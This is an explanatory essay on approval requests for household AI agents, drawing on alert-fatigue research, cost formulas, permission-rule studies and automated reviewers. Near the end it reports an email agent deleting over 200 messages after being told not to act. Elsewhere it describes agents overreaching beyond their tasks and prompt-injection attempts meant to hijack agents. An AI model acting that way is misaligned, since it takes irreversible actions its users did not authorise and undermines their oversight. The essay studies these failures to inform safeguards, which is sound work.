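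Hospitals and clinics have had a similar problem for years. Their record systems interrupt doctors with reminders, such as for a vaccine that is due, and warnings about drug interactions. Accepting an alert means following its advice, so a low acceptance rate in a clinic corresponds to a high approval rate for a household agent's requests. In both cases, the person dismisses the message and carries on.

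In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 1.2 million reminders that 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City received over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of them. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

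The number of patients and visits a clinician handled had no measurable effect on how they responded to alerts, so Ancker and colleagues concluded that the problem was complex work combined with alerts that told people nothing new. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time. Similarly, if a household agent asks every Friday whether to include milk, a parent who has already answered learns that the agent's requests aren't worth reading.

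This study's results conflict in one respect with the work on habituation. If exposure alone wears people down, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then fall. Ancker and colleagues could follow six newly introduced reminders for at least six months, and only one showed that pattern. It was a flu-vaccination reminder, and acceptance probably fell because patients who came in late in the season had already had the injection. Acceptance of the other five showed no clear decline.

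Several differences could explain the disagreement. Vance and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew the right answer, while Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' records after the fact and couldn't tell a careless dismissal from a justified one. The clinicians were also already receiving thousands of reminders a year, so their attention may have been too low to drop much further when new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues' result is still a reason to doubt that repetition alone makes every kind of request less effective.

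Interviews with hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also link fatigue to poorly timed and irrelevant alerts. One participant dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart because they had opened it for another purpose. Some reported little fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A parent who says the agent's requests don't bother them might have stopped relying on those requests too.

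### A model of a reviewer with limited capacity

If every request uses up some attention, asking about more actions can let more harmful ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out when this would happen. In the model, a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* requests and then declines steadily towards a minimum. The reliability at request number *ℓ*, meaning the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action there, is

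$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr).$$

Suppose the capacity *C* is 25. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to request 25, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each request. At request 50, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, so a dangerous action has an even chance of getting through. At request 65, reliability reaches its minimum of 0.2 and stays there.

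Turan applied this simulated reviewer to 125 actions by coding agents, choosing many hard cases and judging 83 of the actions dangerous enough to need approval or a block. A separate model scored each action's risk. Actions below a cutoff went ahead automatically, and the rest went to the reviewer, so a lower cutoff meant asking more often. Turan then looked for the asking rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

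| Capacity *C* | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through when everything is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the best policy requests approval for 80 of the 125 actions (64%), and 42% of the dangerous ones get through. When the agent asks about everything, 57% get through, or about 47 dangerous actions instead of 35. The extra 45 requests include some dangerous actions that would otherwise have gone unchecked, but they also push other dangerous actions later in the queue, where the reviewer is less reliable, and this loss outweighs the gain.

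The best rate of approval requests is far above the reviewer's capacity because the model that scores risk is poor at these hard cases. Any action it allows on its own might be dangerous, so asking even a tired reviewer is worthwhile, up to a point. With a better scoring model, the agent could ask less often.

This is a simulation with an assumed curve, as Turan says. Nobody fitted the capacity, slope or minimum to real people, and the conclusion that too many requests do harm follows from the assumption that each one tires the reviewer. The simulation is also optimistic about the reviewer, who begins at 100% and never falls below 20%, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions. A reviewer who starts that low has little attention to lose, so asking them less often would prevent few misses. The model is more relevant to someone who reads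 requests properly at first and could keep doing so if there were fewer.

### From one session to months at home

The example household receives six requests a day. Some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50 in a session, a number the household would take more than eight days to reach, with sleep, work and cooking in between. We can therefore infer little about a home from the decline in attention within a session. The important questions for a home are whether attention falls over weeks and how much it recovers between requests.

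Turan's formula has no term for recovery, so its results depend heavily on what we assume about rest. If a night's sleep restores the parent's attention completely, six requests a day never exceed a capacity of 25, or even of 10, and attention doesn't decline. If nothing restores it, then with a capacity of 25 the parent's reliability starts to decline on the fifth day, falls to half on the ninth and reaches the minimum on the eleventh.

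The students in the phone experiment fell somewhere between these extremes, and at 4.74 warnings per weekday their workload was close to the household's. After a break of at least a day, their odds of rejecting a forbidden permission roughly doubled, though the estimate is imprecise. They still declined over the three weeks. For the warnings that never changed, Vance and colleagues fitted a curve whose main part, leaving out the boost after a break, gives the chance of a correct rejection as

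$$P(k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2.082 - 0.027k)}},$$

where *k* is the number of warnings that the student has already seen. It starts at 89%, falls to 72% after 42 warnings and reaches 54% after 71, which is about as many as the average student saw.

If a parent in the example household followed the same curve, they would be at 72% after one week and 54% after 12 days. With 14 requests a week, near the middle of the range the household might accept, reaching 54% would take five weeks. On this calculation, asking less often only postpones the decline. The real benefit could be larger, because the calculation leaves out any recovery of attention during the longer gaps between requests.

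Nobody has tested whether parents follow this curve, and they could do better or worse than the students. About a third of the students' warnings included a forbidden permission, whereas a competent agent's mistakes would be much rarer and so easier to miss. The agent's requests also arrive among many other messages, and a parent might be tired of notifications before the first request. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users who received nearly 26 notifications a day on average. In another study they cite, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and more than half of those who ignored it blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general.

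However, the household's requests vary more than the students' did. A grocery order, a dentist appointment and a reply to a teacher don't look alike unless the product shows them all in the same box. The family also has its own money and plans at stake, while the students were doing a daily chore for course credit.

Evidence over longer periods is thin and mixed. Ancker and colleagues found no general decline for their six new reminders. They also cite a randomised trial of alerts prompting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical study, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The example household's agent would send more than 1,500 requests in that time. A family would find such a slow decline hard to notice, because nearly all of the requests would be harmless and leaving them unread would cause no problems on most days.

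The decline probably won't affect all mistakes equally. A parent who glances at an order for school shoes may spot the wrong size even when tired, because they know the child's size. But an electricity bill with new bank details looks almost the same as the ones they approved in earlier months, and they would have to read the account number to notice the difference.

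## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

The example household's agent takes 42 consequential actions a week, and the family might tolerate between eight and 20 approval requests in that time. The agent therefore has to take at least half of these actions without asking, and the family needs a way to choose which ones.

### Five criteria for sorting actions

Reversibility is a natural first criterion, because a mistake that the family can easily undo does little harm. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside the user's project without a check by the automated reviewer, since programmers can look through the edits afterwards and restore an earlier version. Moving a calendar entry is similarly easy to reverse. Buying a non-refundable ticket is not, and buying shoes online falls in between, because somebody has to repack them and take them to the post office to return them.

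The size of the loss matters separately from reversibility, since many irreversible mistakes are trivial. A yoghurt can't be returned once the children have eaten it, but buying the wrong flavour is too small a mistake to justify interrupting someone for approval. The loss includes time spent fixing the mistake as well as money.

An action that affects other people can also cause problems that the person answering the agent may not notice, such as a clash with the other parent's plans. In one example from Anthropic, a programmer told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job could have belonged to a colleague. Similarly, an agent told to cancel "the dentist" in a family of four could cancel the wrong person's appointment.

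That example also involves the agent's uncertainty about the request. Uncertainty raises the chance of an error but not the harm it would do, so an agent can be very unsure about something that hardly matters.

Novelty covers cases where the agent is confident but has little experience to justify it. When an electricity bill arrives with new bank details, the agent knows which bill the family wants to pay and may have paid that supplier correctly for two years, but it has never sent money to this account. Even on familiar tasks, a clean record doesn't rule out frequent mistakes. After 20 grocery orders without a mistake, the agent's true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

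If the agent asked whenever any of these criteria applied, it would ask about nearly everything, since most consequential actions cost money or affect somebody else. The family has to weigh the criteria against one another and against the inconvenience of being interrupted.

### When a request is worth its cost

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a way to decide which actions need a person's approval. Horvitz had worked at Microsoft Research on LookOut, a program that analysed each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

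Horvitz compares such options by their expected utility, which is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. If *g* is the probability that the user wants the action, then

$$EU(\text{act}) = g\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-g)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

$$EU(\text{ask}) = g\,u(\text{ask, wanted}) + (1-g)\,u(\text{ask, unwanted})$$

If the person wants the action, asking first is usually a little worse than just doing it, because the interruption gains nothing, but if they don't want it, asking is usually much better. This gives two thresholds for *g*. The software should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the higher one.

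A family has normally given its agent the task already, so the choice is mainly between acting and asking. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong (1 − *g*), *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *c* the cost of asking and *q* the catch rate. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the family pays *c* every time, and the person still misses a share 1 − *q* of the errors. Asking is better when

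$$c + p(1-q)L < pL,$$

which simplifies to

$$p \times L \times q > c.$$

The left side is the average loss that a request prevents. In the example household, *c* is $0.75. The table uses a catch rate of 0.8 for an attentive parent and 0.136 for one who does no better than Anthropic's paid testers.

| Action | Chance of error | Loss in dollars | Catch rate | Loss prevented in dollars | Better choice |
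|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery substitution | 10% | 4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | Act |
| Ordinary order | 5% | 60 | 0.8 | 2.40 | Ask |
| Non-refundable flight | 3% | 900 | 0.8 | 21.60 | Ask |
| Ordinary order | 5% | 60 | 0.136 | 0.41 | Act |
| Non-refundable flight | 3% | 900 | 0.136 | 3.67 | Ask |

The grocery substitution is the most likely to be wrong but the least worth asking about. An agent that asked only when its confidence fell below 95% would make the wrong choice at both ends of the table, asking about the substitution and booking the flight without approval.

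*L* is smaller when an action can be reversed. The family loses the full 60 dollars on a wrong order only if they can't return it. If they can return it at a cost of 15 dollars in postage and time, asking for approval prevents a loss of just 0.60 dollars on average, and the agent should order without asking.

In the fourth row, the agent asks less when the person checking is careless, because a request that almost nobody reads costs 75 cents and prevents only 41 cents of loss. Dropping it saves the family 34 cents per order but leaves an expected loss of 3 dollars, so the family would gain far more from a request it actually reads, or from some other protection.

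The formula also leaves out the effect of each request on the others. If approval fatigue sets in, one more request about groceries makes the parent slightly less likely to notice a problem with the flight. If *q* fell by one percentage point, the expected loss on that flight alone would rise by 27 cents, raising the real cost of the grocery request from 75 cents to about $1.02. Requests that are barely worth sending according to the formula are therefore probably not worth sending.

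Families will rarely know *p* precisely. For small purchases, a rough estimate from the agent's recent mistakes is enough, because the break-even error rate, *c*/(*qL*), is high (23% for the grocery substitution). For the flight it is about 0.1%, and the agent would need almost 2,900 correct bookings in a row to demonstrate an error rate that low. No family will book that many flights, so it makes sense for the agent to keep asking about expensive ones, however good its record.

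### Losses that money measures badly

Suppose the agent drafts a reply to the class teacher explaining why a child will be absent, and mentions a diagnosis that the parents wanted to keep private. A rule that requires approval only for spending would let the agent send the reply, because it costs nothing, but the parents can't make the teacher forget the diagnosis.

The formula can still help if we turn it around. If 2% of such messages contain a serious mistake and the parent catches 80% of them, asking pays when the loss exceeds

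$$\frac{0.75}{0.02 \times 0.8} \approx 47 \text{ dollars.}$$

The parent only has to decide whether they would pay more than 47 dollars to undo the mistake, not exactly how much. They probably wouldn't pay that for a wrong answer about who is bringing the swimming kit, but they probably would for the diagnosis or for an irritable complaint sent in their name. "Messages to the school" is therefore too broad a class to treat in one way, since the content matters more than the recipient.

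Even when only money is at stake, the price of an action can be a poor measure of its harm. An unexpected 60-dollar payment that merely annoys one family could overdraw another's account. Horvitz values outcomes on a scale from zero to one instead of in money, so a loss can count for more than its price. LookOut also let users skip the valuation and set the two thresholds directly, though Horvitz notes that doing so still implies some judgement about the outcomes.

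However we measure the loss, the parent who answers is estimating how much the mistake would matter to the child, and the child might mind the teacher knowing much more than the parent thinks. A family could agree that the agent will never share some information outside the household without the consent of the person it concerns, even when the formula would allow it.

### Questions about what the person wants

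An approval request is useful when the person rejects a wrong action, while a clarifying question is useful when different answers would lead the agent to do different things. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the family wants the 7:10 train and a 30% chance that it wants the 9:40, and that booking the wrong train would be as bad as losing 20 dollars. If the agent books the 7:10 without asking, the expected loss is 6 dollars. If the parent is sure to know the answer, asking removes that loss in exchange for a bother equivalent to losing 75 cents.

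Now suppose the 9:40 is sold out. The agent is just as unsure what the family would have preferred, but asking is pointless because it can only book the 7:10. The *value of information* is how much better the agent's decision is expected to be once it has the answer, and here it is zero. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that, in general, a question has no positive information value if its answer changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor what it is authorised to do, nor the value of its later actions. An agent may be certain that the parent will agree to a payment and still need to ask, because it isn't authorised to pay without the "yes".

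*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method called REVOIR. A language model lists several things the user might have meant and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates how a user with each meaning in mind would answer a question, and estimates how good its best action would be after each answer. REVOIR asks the question only if the expected improvement over acting immediately is greater than a penalty for asking.

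On ADAPT, a benchmark of household tasks in which the agent has to respect a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did around 6% better than an agent that always asked, so more questions didn't mean better results. General-purpose reasoning agents were worse at judging when to ask, and they asked less as the researchers increased their reasoning effort. A family therefore can't assume that a more capable model will know when to check.

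These results come from users simulated by another language model. A simulated user always answers, while a parent may be driving or may not have thought about the matter yet. Even the best result left more than 40% of the preferences unmet.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on tasks that included recommending flights and shopping from vague requests. It matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The two exceptions were in a guessing game that mixed animals with medical diagnoses. The method lost to the best alternative when the penalty per question was at its two highest levels, and at the very highest it did worse than an agent that asked nothing. This matters for a household because interrupting a busy parent should also carry a high penalty. The method also gave every question the same penalty, as the formula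 above does, so the tenth interruption of the day counts the same as the first.

Outside a simulation, it is hard to know whether a question was worth asking. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) addresses this by turning each decision into an optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate how much worse the plan would be without each missing fact. A family can apply a cruder test to its past answers. If the agent would have bought the same pasta whatever the parent replied, it can stop asking about pasta.

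### Execute, ask or refuse

Some actions are so harmful that the agent should reject them without asking, because a person might approve them. For example, if the agent asks whether to send the family's passport scans to an unknown address, a tired parent may press "approve".

In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to label each proposed action "execute", "ask" or "refuse". "Ask" is for actions that are acceptable in principle but whose purpose or target is unclear, and "refuse" is for actions that are unacceptable whatever the user intended. Most earlier checking models only label actions safe or unsafe, so they treat a doubtful action the same as a plainly harmful one.

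Chen and colleagues had an agent carry out tasks on nine working systems, including email, team chat, file sharing and health records. These tasks and adapted examples from earlier benchmarks gave them 9,203 actions to label. Two language models chose the labels, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. They also paired tasks with short profiles of the user. A cautious user wanted to confirm anything irreversible, while a permissive one had cleared routine work in advance, so the correct answer for the same action could depend on the user. A third profile imitated an attack by including an instruction to ignore a safety limit.

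The model produces a probability for each outcome. If "refuse" is the most likely, the action stops there. Otherwise, the model calculates

$$q_E = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A},$$

where *p*<sub>E</sub> and *p*<sub>A</sub> are the probabilities of "execute" and "ask". It executes the action if *q*<sub>E</sub> reaches a threshold that the operator sets, and asks if it doesn't. Raising the threshold produces more requests and lowering it produces fewer, but neither changes what the model refuses.

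An agent can over-ask, by checking with a person about an action it should have just taken, or under-ask, by going ahead when it should have checked. DeepSeek-V3 over-asked on only 3.7% of the actions that didn't require asking, but under-asked on more than 57% of those that did. The strongest general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the right outcome about 70–73% of the time. Safety Sentry was more accurate than any of them and had low rates of both errors.

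That comparison favours Safety Sentry, because Chen and colleagues trained it on labels like those in the test but gave the other models only instructions. The systems were also built for organisations, and 34% of the test actions called for asking a person, a share that should be much smaller in a home. If 40 of the household's 42 weekly actions could safely go ahead, an over-ask rate of 5% would produce two needless requests a week, which the family could easily tolerate. Whether the arrangement was safe enough would then depend on the under-ask rate at the same setting.

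A single threshold is also hard to reconcile with the formula, in which the acceptable chance of error is 23% for a grocery substitution and 0.1% for the flight. The model may have learned some of this difference from its training labels, but the threshold is the same however much a mistake would cost. A household product would probably need a stricter threshold for expensive actions than for cheap ones.

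### Acting first and leaving time to cancel

Instead of asking for approval, an agent can act, notify the person, and give them time to undo the action. When Amazon's Auto Buy places an order, Amazon notifies the customer and allows free cancellation for 24 hours. According to wording that Modern Retail found in Amazon's assistant, the item ships only after that window, so a customer who cancels in time should have nothing to send back.

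For the 60-dollar order, we can compare this with asking. Suppose that reading the notice takes 15 seconds at a moment that suits the parent, which costs 12.5 cents with no switching time. If the parent notices and cancels a share *u* of the wrong orders in time, the expected cost is

$$0.125 + 0.05 \times 60 \times (1-u),$$

leaving out the small effort of cancelling. Asking an attentive parent costs 0.75 + 0.60 = 1.35 dollars, including the errors they miss. The undo window is cheaper as long as *u* is above about 59%. So the parent can miss twice as many mistakes as they would with an approval request, and the family still comes out level.

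Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' study with simulated users supports the same conclusion. When users could easily correct the assistant after it had acted, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no benefit. But the researchers tested this on answers to ambiguous questions, where reading a wrong first answer takes only a few seconds. The result doesn't carry over to actions that are harder to correct, such as an order that has already shipped.

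An undo window protects the family only if somebody recognises the mistake before it closes. A parent may see from the notice that the agent bought the wrong product, but they may not find out that the shoes are too small until the child tries them on, days after the 24 hours have passed. They then depend on the shop's returns policy. Timing is a particular problem with Auto Buy because a request stays active for six months. The price could fall while the family is on holiday, or after someone has bought the same item elsewhere and forgotten about the request.

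Other actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The agent may be able to restore a cancelled appointment in the calendar, but the clinic may have given the slot to another patient. An undo window also does little for other people who acted on the mistake, such as a grandparent who changed plans because the agent moved the school pick-up.

For these actions, an agent can often do the work and leave out the final step. Horvitz recommends "doing less" when software is unsure, and LookOut showed the user a whole week of the calendar when it couldn't identify the day. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes both Auto Buy, which completes the purchase, and Scheduled Actions, which can put items in the cart for the customer to review before checkout. Similarly, an agent could leave its reply to the teacher in the drafts folder for the parent to read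 when they choose, but the teacher gets no reply if nobody opens the draft.

### Letting a model check instead

An automated reviewer takes almost none of the family's attention, so by the formula it is worth running on every action even if it catches only some errors. It may also block harmless actions. When Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' coding agents, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. At that rate, the example household would have a harmless action blocked about once every six weeks.

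The automated reviewer can also make some requests unnecessary. Suppose a 300-dollar bill has a 2% chance of being fraudulent. Asking an attentive parent prevents an average loss of 4.80 dollars and costs 75 cents. If the reviewer had already stopped 89% of fraudulent bills, as Anthropic's did with dangerous commands, asking would prevent a loss of only about 53 cents, so the agent could pay without asking. The 89% comes from coding, though, and a fraudulent bill may be harder to recognise than a destructive command. The reviewer also lacks the family's knowledge of shoe sizes and tastes, so requests about those stay as valuable as before.

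In real use, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged coding sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what proportion of sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, 10,000 manual sessions would include 6.3 with serious harm and 10,000 automatic sessions would include 7.2, so manual approval would look slightly safer. They could just as well have flagged a larger share of manual sessions, which would widen the gap. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.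 The work may differ between modes too, since Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who follow that advice put their riskiest work in the manual group, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

Anthropic also commissioned tests of prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. This is a danger for an agent that shops on unfamiliar sites, and a parent would seldom see the instructions. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against its models with automated review on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when the same models ran without any permission checks, so nearly all the protection came from the models' resistance to these attacks.

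A more basic objection to automated review is that the vendor's model decides what the user would accept. Anthropic's own analysis shows why this is a serious worry. The company's automated reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In most of the missed cases of overreach that Anthropic examined, though, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a programmer's request to clean up some code doesn't give permission to overwrite its history.

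Families often give vague instructions. "Sort out Saturday" might authorise the agent to move a haircut, but probably not to cancel a visit to a grandparent, and the difference depends on things the parent never typed. The company may also benefit from a broad interpretation. For example, if a shop's own model decided which purchases customers would have accepted, the shop would earn money when the model interpreted their instructions generously.

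In the vendor's defence, its choices already determine when an agent asks for approval, and a person who approves 86% of dangerous commands isn't exercising much judgement either. Anthropic lets users add their own rules about what to block and what to trust, and its reviewer is supposed to never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. The objection is therefore weaker for theft and data leaks, where nearly every customer wants the same thing, than for messages, appointments and purchases. Wrong approvals are also harder to discover than wrong blocks, because someone may notice when a blocked task stalls, but the family will see a wrong approval only if it checks what the agent did.

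## Setting standing rules and spending limits

Standing rules let a family decide in advance what the agent may do. No family will work out the expected loss for each of 42 actions a week, and it may not want the vendor's model to decide instead. In the simplest version, the family chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. "Allow" and "never" settle future cases, while "ask" postpones each decision until the agent is about to act.

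### How software matches an action to a rule

An agent acts through tools, which are operations from other services, such as sending an email or transferring money. The tools have technical names, so software has to work out which of the family's rules applies to each one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a program to do this, placed between the agent and its tools. When the agent first finds a tool, a language model uses the tool's name, description and accepted inputs to label its likely consequences. When the agent later tries to use the tool, the program looks up the rule for each label, then runs the action, asks the user or blocks it.

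If several rules apply, the program follows the strictest. For example, if the agent is about to pay for a school trip through a form that includes a child's medical details, a "never" rule on private information would block the form even if the family allows spending. If no rule matches, or the model has low confidence in its labels, the program asks the family.

The labels are sometimes wrong. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, and the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Asking the user about low-confidence cases reduced this only to 11%, because the model gave most of its wrong labels with high confidence. The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, many of them for software developers, so a household might see fewer errors. But the program also labels each tool without considering the details of each use, so an email tool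 gets the same label whether the message goes to a grandparent or a stranger. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Yan also tested whether such rules protect people, using correct labels fixed in advance so that labelling errors couldn't affect the result. The 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in the software industry. In a session of about 11 minutes, each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent sorted out an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

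One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaches, to the participant. The third group first wrote a rule for each of the four consequences. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, had none of these consequences, so they ran automatically for this group.

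| | Approving each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person got through. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all of the necessary actions.

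The rules cut the number of requests by about 40% but didn't reliably save time. The adjusted saving was 13 seconds, and the data are compatible with anything from a saving of 46 seconds to a loss of 21. Yan's figures imply that writing the rules took about 31 of the 129 seconds, so a second day under the same rules would have taken about 98. A household could save more time, because answering a request at home can mean leaving another task, while the participants sat in front of the simulation throughout. At the example household's 1.5 minutes per request, seven fewer requests would save more than ten minutes.

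The loss of protection is harder to explain. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so the agent still asked them about most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaches that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

The participants who set rules approved 67% of the overreaches they saw, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Their approval rate was higher for all seven overreaches, including reading private messages (74% against 35%). The large number of "ask" rules doesn't explain why they said yes so often.

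Part of this gap probably arose because cautious participants who chose "never" for private information didn't see those requests, so the requests went to more permissive participants. But this can't explain the group's lower overall blocking rate, which includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. Having fewer requests doesn't seem to explain it either, since the group with automated review had slightly fewer still and blocked more. Perhaps people who had written "ask" saw each request as a sign that their rule was working, and felt less need to scrutinise the action. This is a guess, because Yan didn't collect participants' reasons, and the three designs differed in several ways at once.

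Yan assigned participants at random at first, but then recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules. These later recruits didn't create the gap, because rule writers in the original random sample also blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the people approving each action. However, that sample included only 16 rule writers.

The categories may have encouraged people to choose "ask". One spending rule had to cover both the 35-dollar airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass nobody had requested, so "never" would have blocked both. This doesn't explain the choices about private information, where both actions were overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". If all 35 had chosen "never" for this category, the group would have blocked about 54% of the overreach instead of 40%, without blocking any necessary actions. Participants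 couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, but a family could reasonably decide in advance that its agent should not read private messages.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts every action outside the assigned tasks as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everybody approved. A traveller might also want 12-dollar insurance. There is stronger evidence of lapses. Before the simulated day, participants said which kinds of action the agent should never take, yet they approved 24 of the 56 requests for such actions. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or stopped applying their own standard.

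Feeling in control was no guide to protection, because participants reported a similar level of control in all three groups.

We should be cautious about applying these results to families, because the study is a preprint describing one short session with no real money or messages. A parent who has answered ten requests about milk might change "ask" to "allow", but the session was too short for anyone to do that. The blocking rates may also be higher than they would be at home, because more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach. In a real household, overreach should be much rarer and, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, easier to miss.

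Rules should be narrow enough that the family can accept "allow" or "never". Yan also suggests that before a user chooses an "ask" rule, the app should show how many requests it is likely to produce.

### Predicting permissions from past decisions

Software could spare the family some of this work by learning its preferences. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this for data sharing in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 US adults to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which information it could give to which services. Participants could allow or refuse each piece of information, either every time or just that once.

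The prediction model combines a language model, which reads the person's profile and earlier decisions, with a second model that adds recommendations based on people with a similar record. It predicted 66.9% of the answers correctly with no earlier decisions from the person, 77.7% with their decisions on one to four tasks, and 85.1% with the full record of four to 16 tasks.

A program that always chose to share would have done slightly better than the first figure, since participants wanted to share the information in 69% of the decisions tested. The gain from a few earlier decisions is more encouraging, because a family could supply that many in an evening.

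Even with the full record, the model would have shared 15.2% of the items that people wanted to withhold, and withheld 14.8% of those they wanted to share. In 100 decisions, that means about five wrong disclosures and ten wrong refusals. The wrong disclosures are worse because nobody can take them back. When people would have let the agent share payment details, the model refused 87.5% of the time, so an agent that relied on it would seldom complete a checkout.

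The model can also be set to act only when it is confident and leave the rest to the user. At a strict setting, it made only 25.9% of the decisions and got 94.4% of those right. Out of 100 requests, a parent would still have to answer 74, and the model would get one or two of the other 26 wrong.

Real households could be harder to predict. Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, but more than half of participants' answers applied to only one occasion. Participants were also less consistent about shopping, finance and travel, where a household agent would do much of its work. In these areas, 32–44% gave the same answer to every request, compared with about 85% for entertainment and smart-home devices.

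People's past decisions may be poor examples for a model to learn from. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of information, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A model trained on those decisions would learn to overshare, so it seems safer for the software to suggest a rule and let a person confirm it. For example, Yan proposes that after a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the app could offer to stop asking about messages to that person while still asking about new recipients.

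### Why "confirm before acting" isn't an enforced limit

Some agents let users write rules in ordinary sentences but may not follow them. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but on the real one it deleted more than 200 emails without her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

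*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the agent lost its safety instruction through compaction while processing the larger inbox. In compaction, the software replaces some of the earlier text with a summary when a task becomes too long for the language model to take in at once. If the instruction was lost this way, the successful weeks on the test inbox gave false reassurance, because a small inbox might never have triggered compaction.

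Even if the instruction had survived, the agent would still have had to interpret and follow it. Wang and colleagues point out that plain-language rules rely on the model to obey them, even though the model itself may be mistaken or hijacked. They compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave. Yue's agent later apologised and told her it wouldn't happen again, as IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* recounts, but the software could lose that promise just as it had lost her instruction.

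An enforced limit works outside the model. If the email service had given the agent permission to read messages but not delete them, the service would have refused every deletion, whether or not the agent remembered its instructions. A household should therefore check what its agent's accounts allow before relying on instructions typed into the chat.

### Limits that payment systems enforce

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard Google announced in September 2025, applies the same idea to spending. It lets a shop and a payment provider check what the user has authorised. The user's authorisation is a mandate, a digitally signed record that the agent can't alter without detection.

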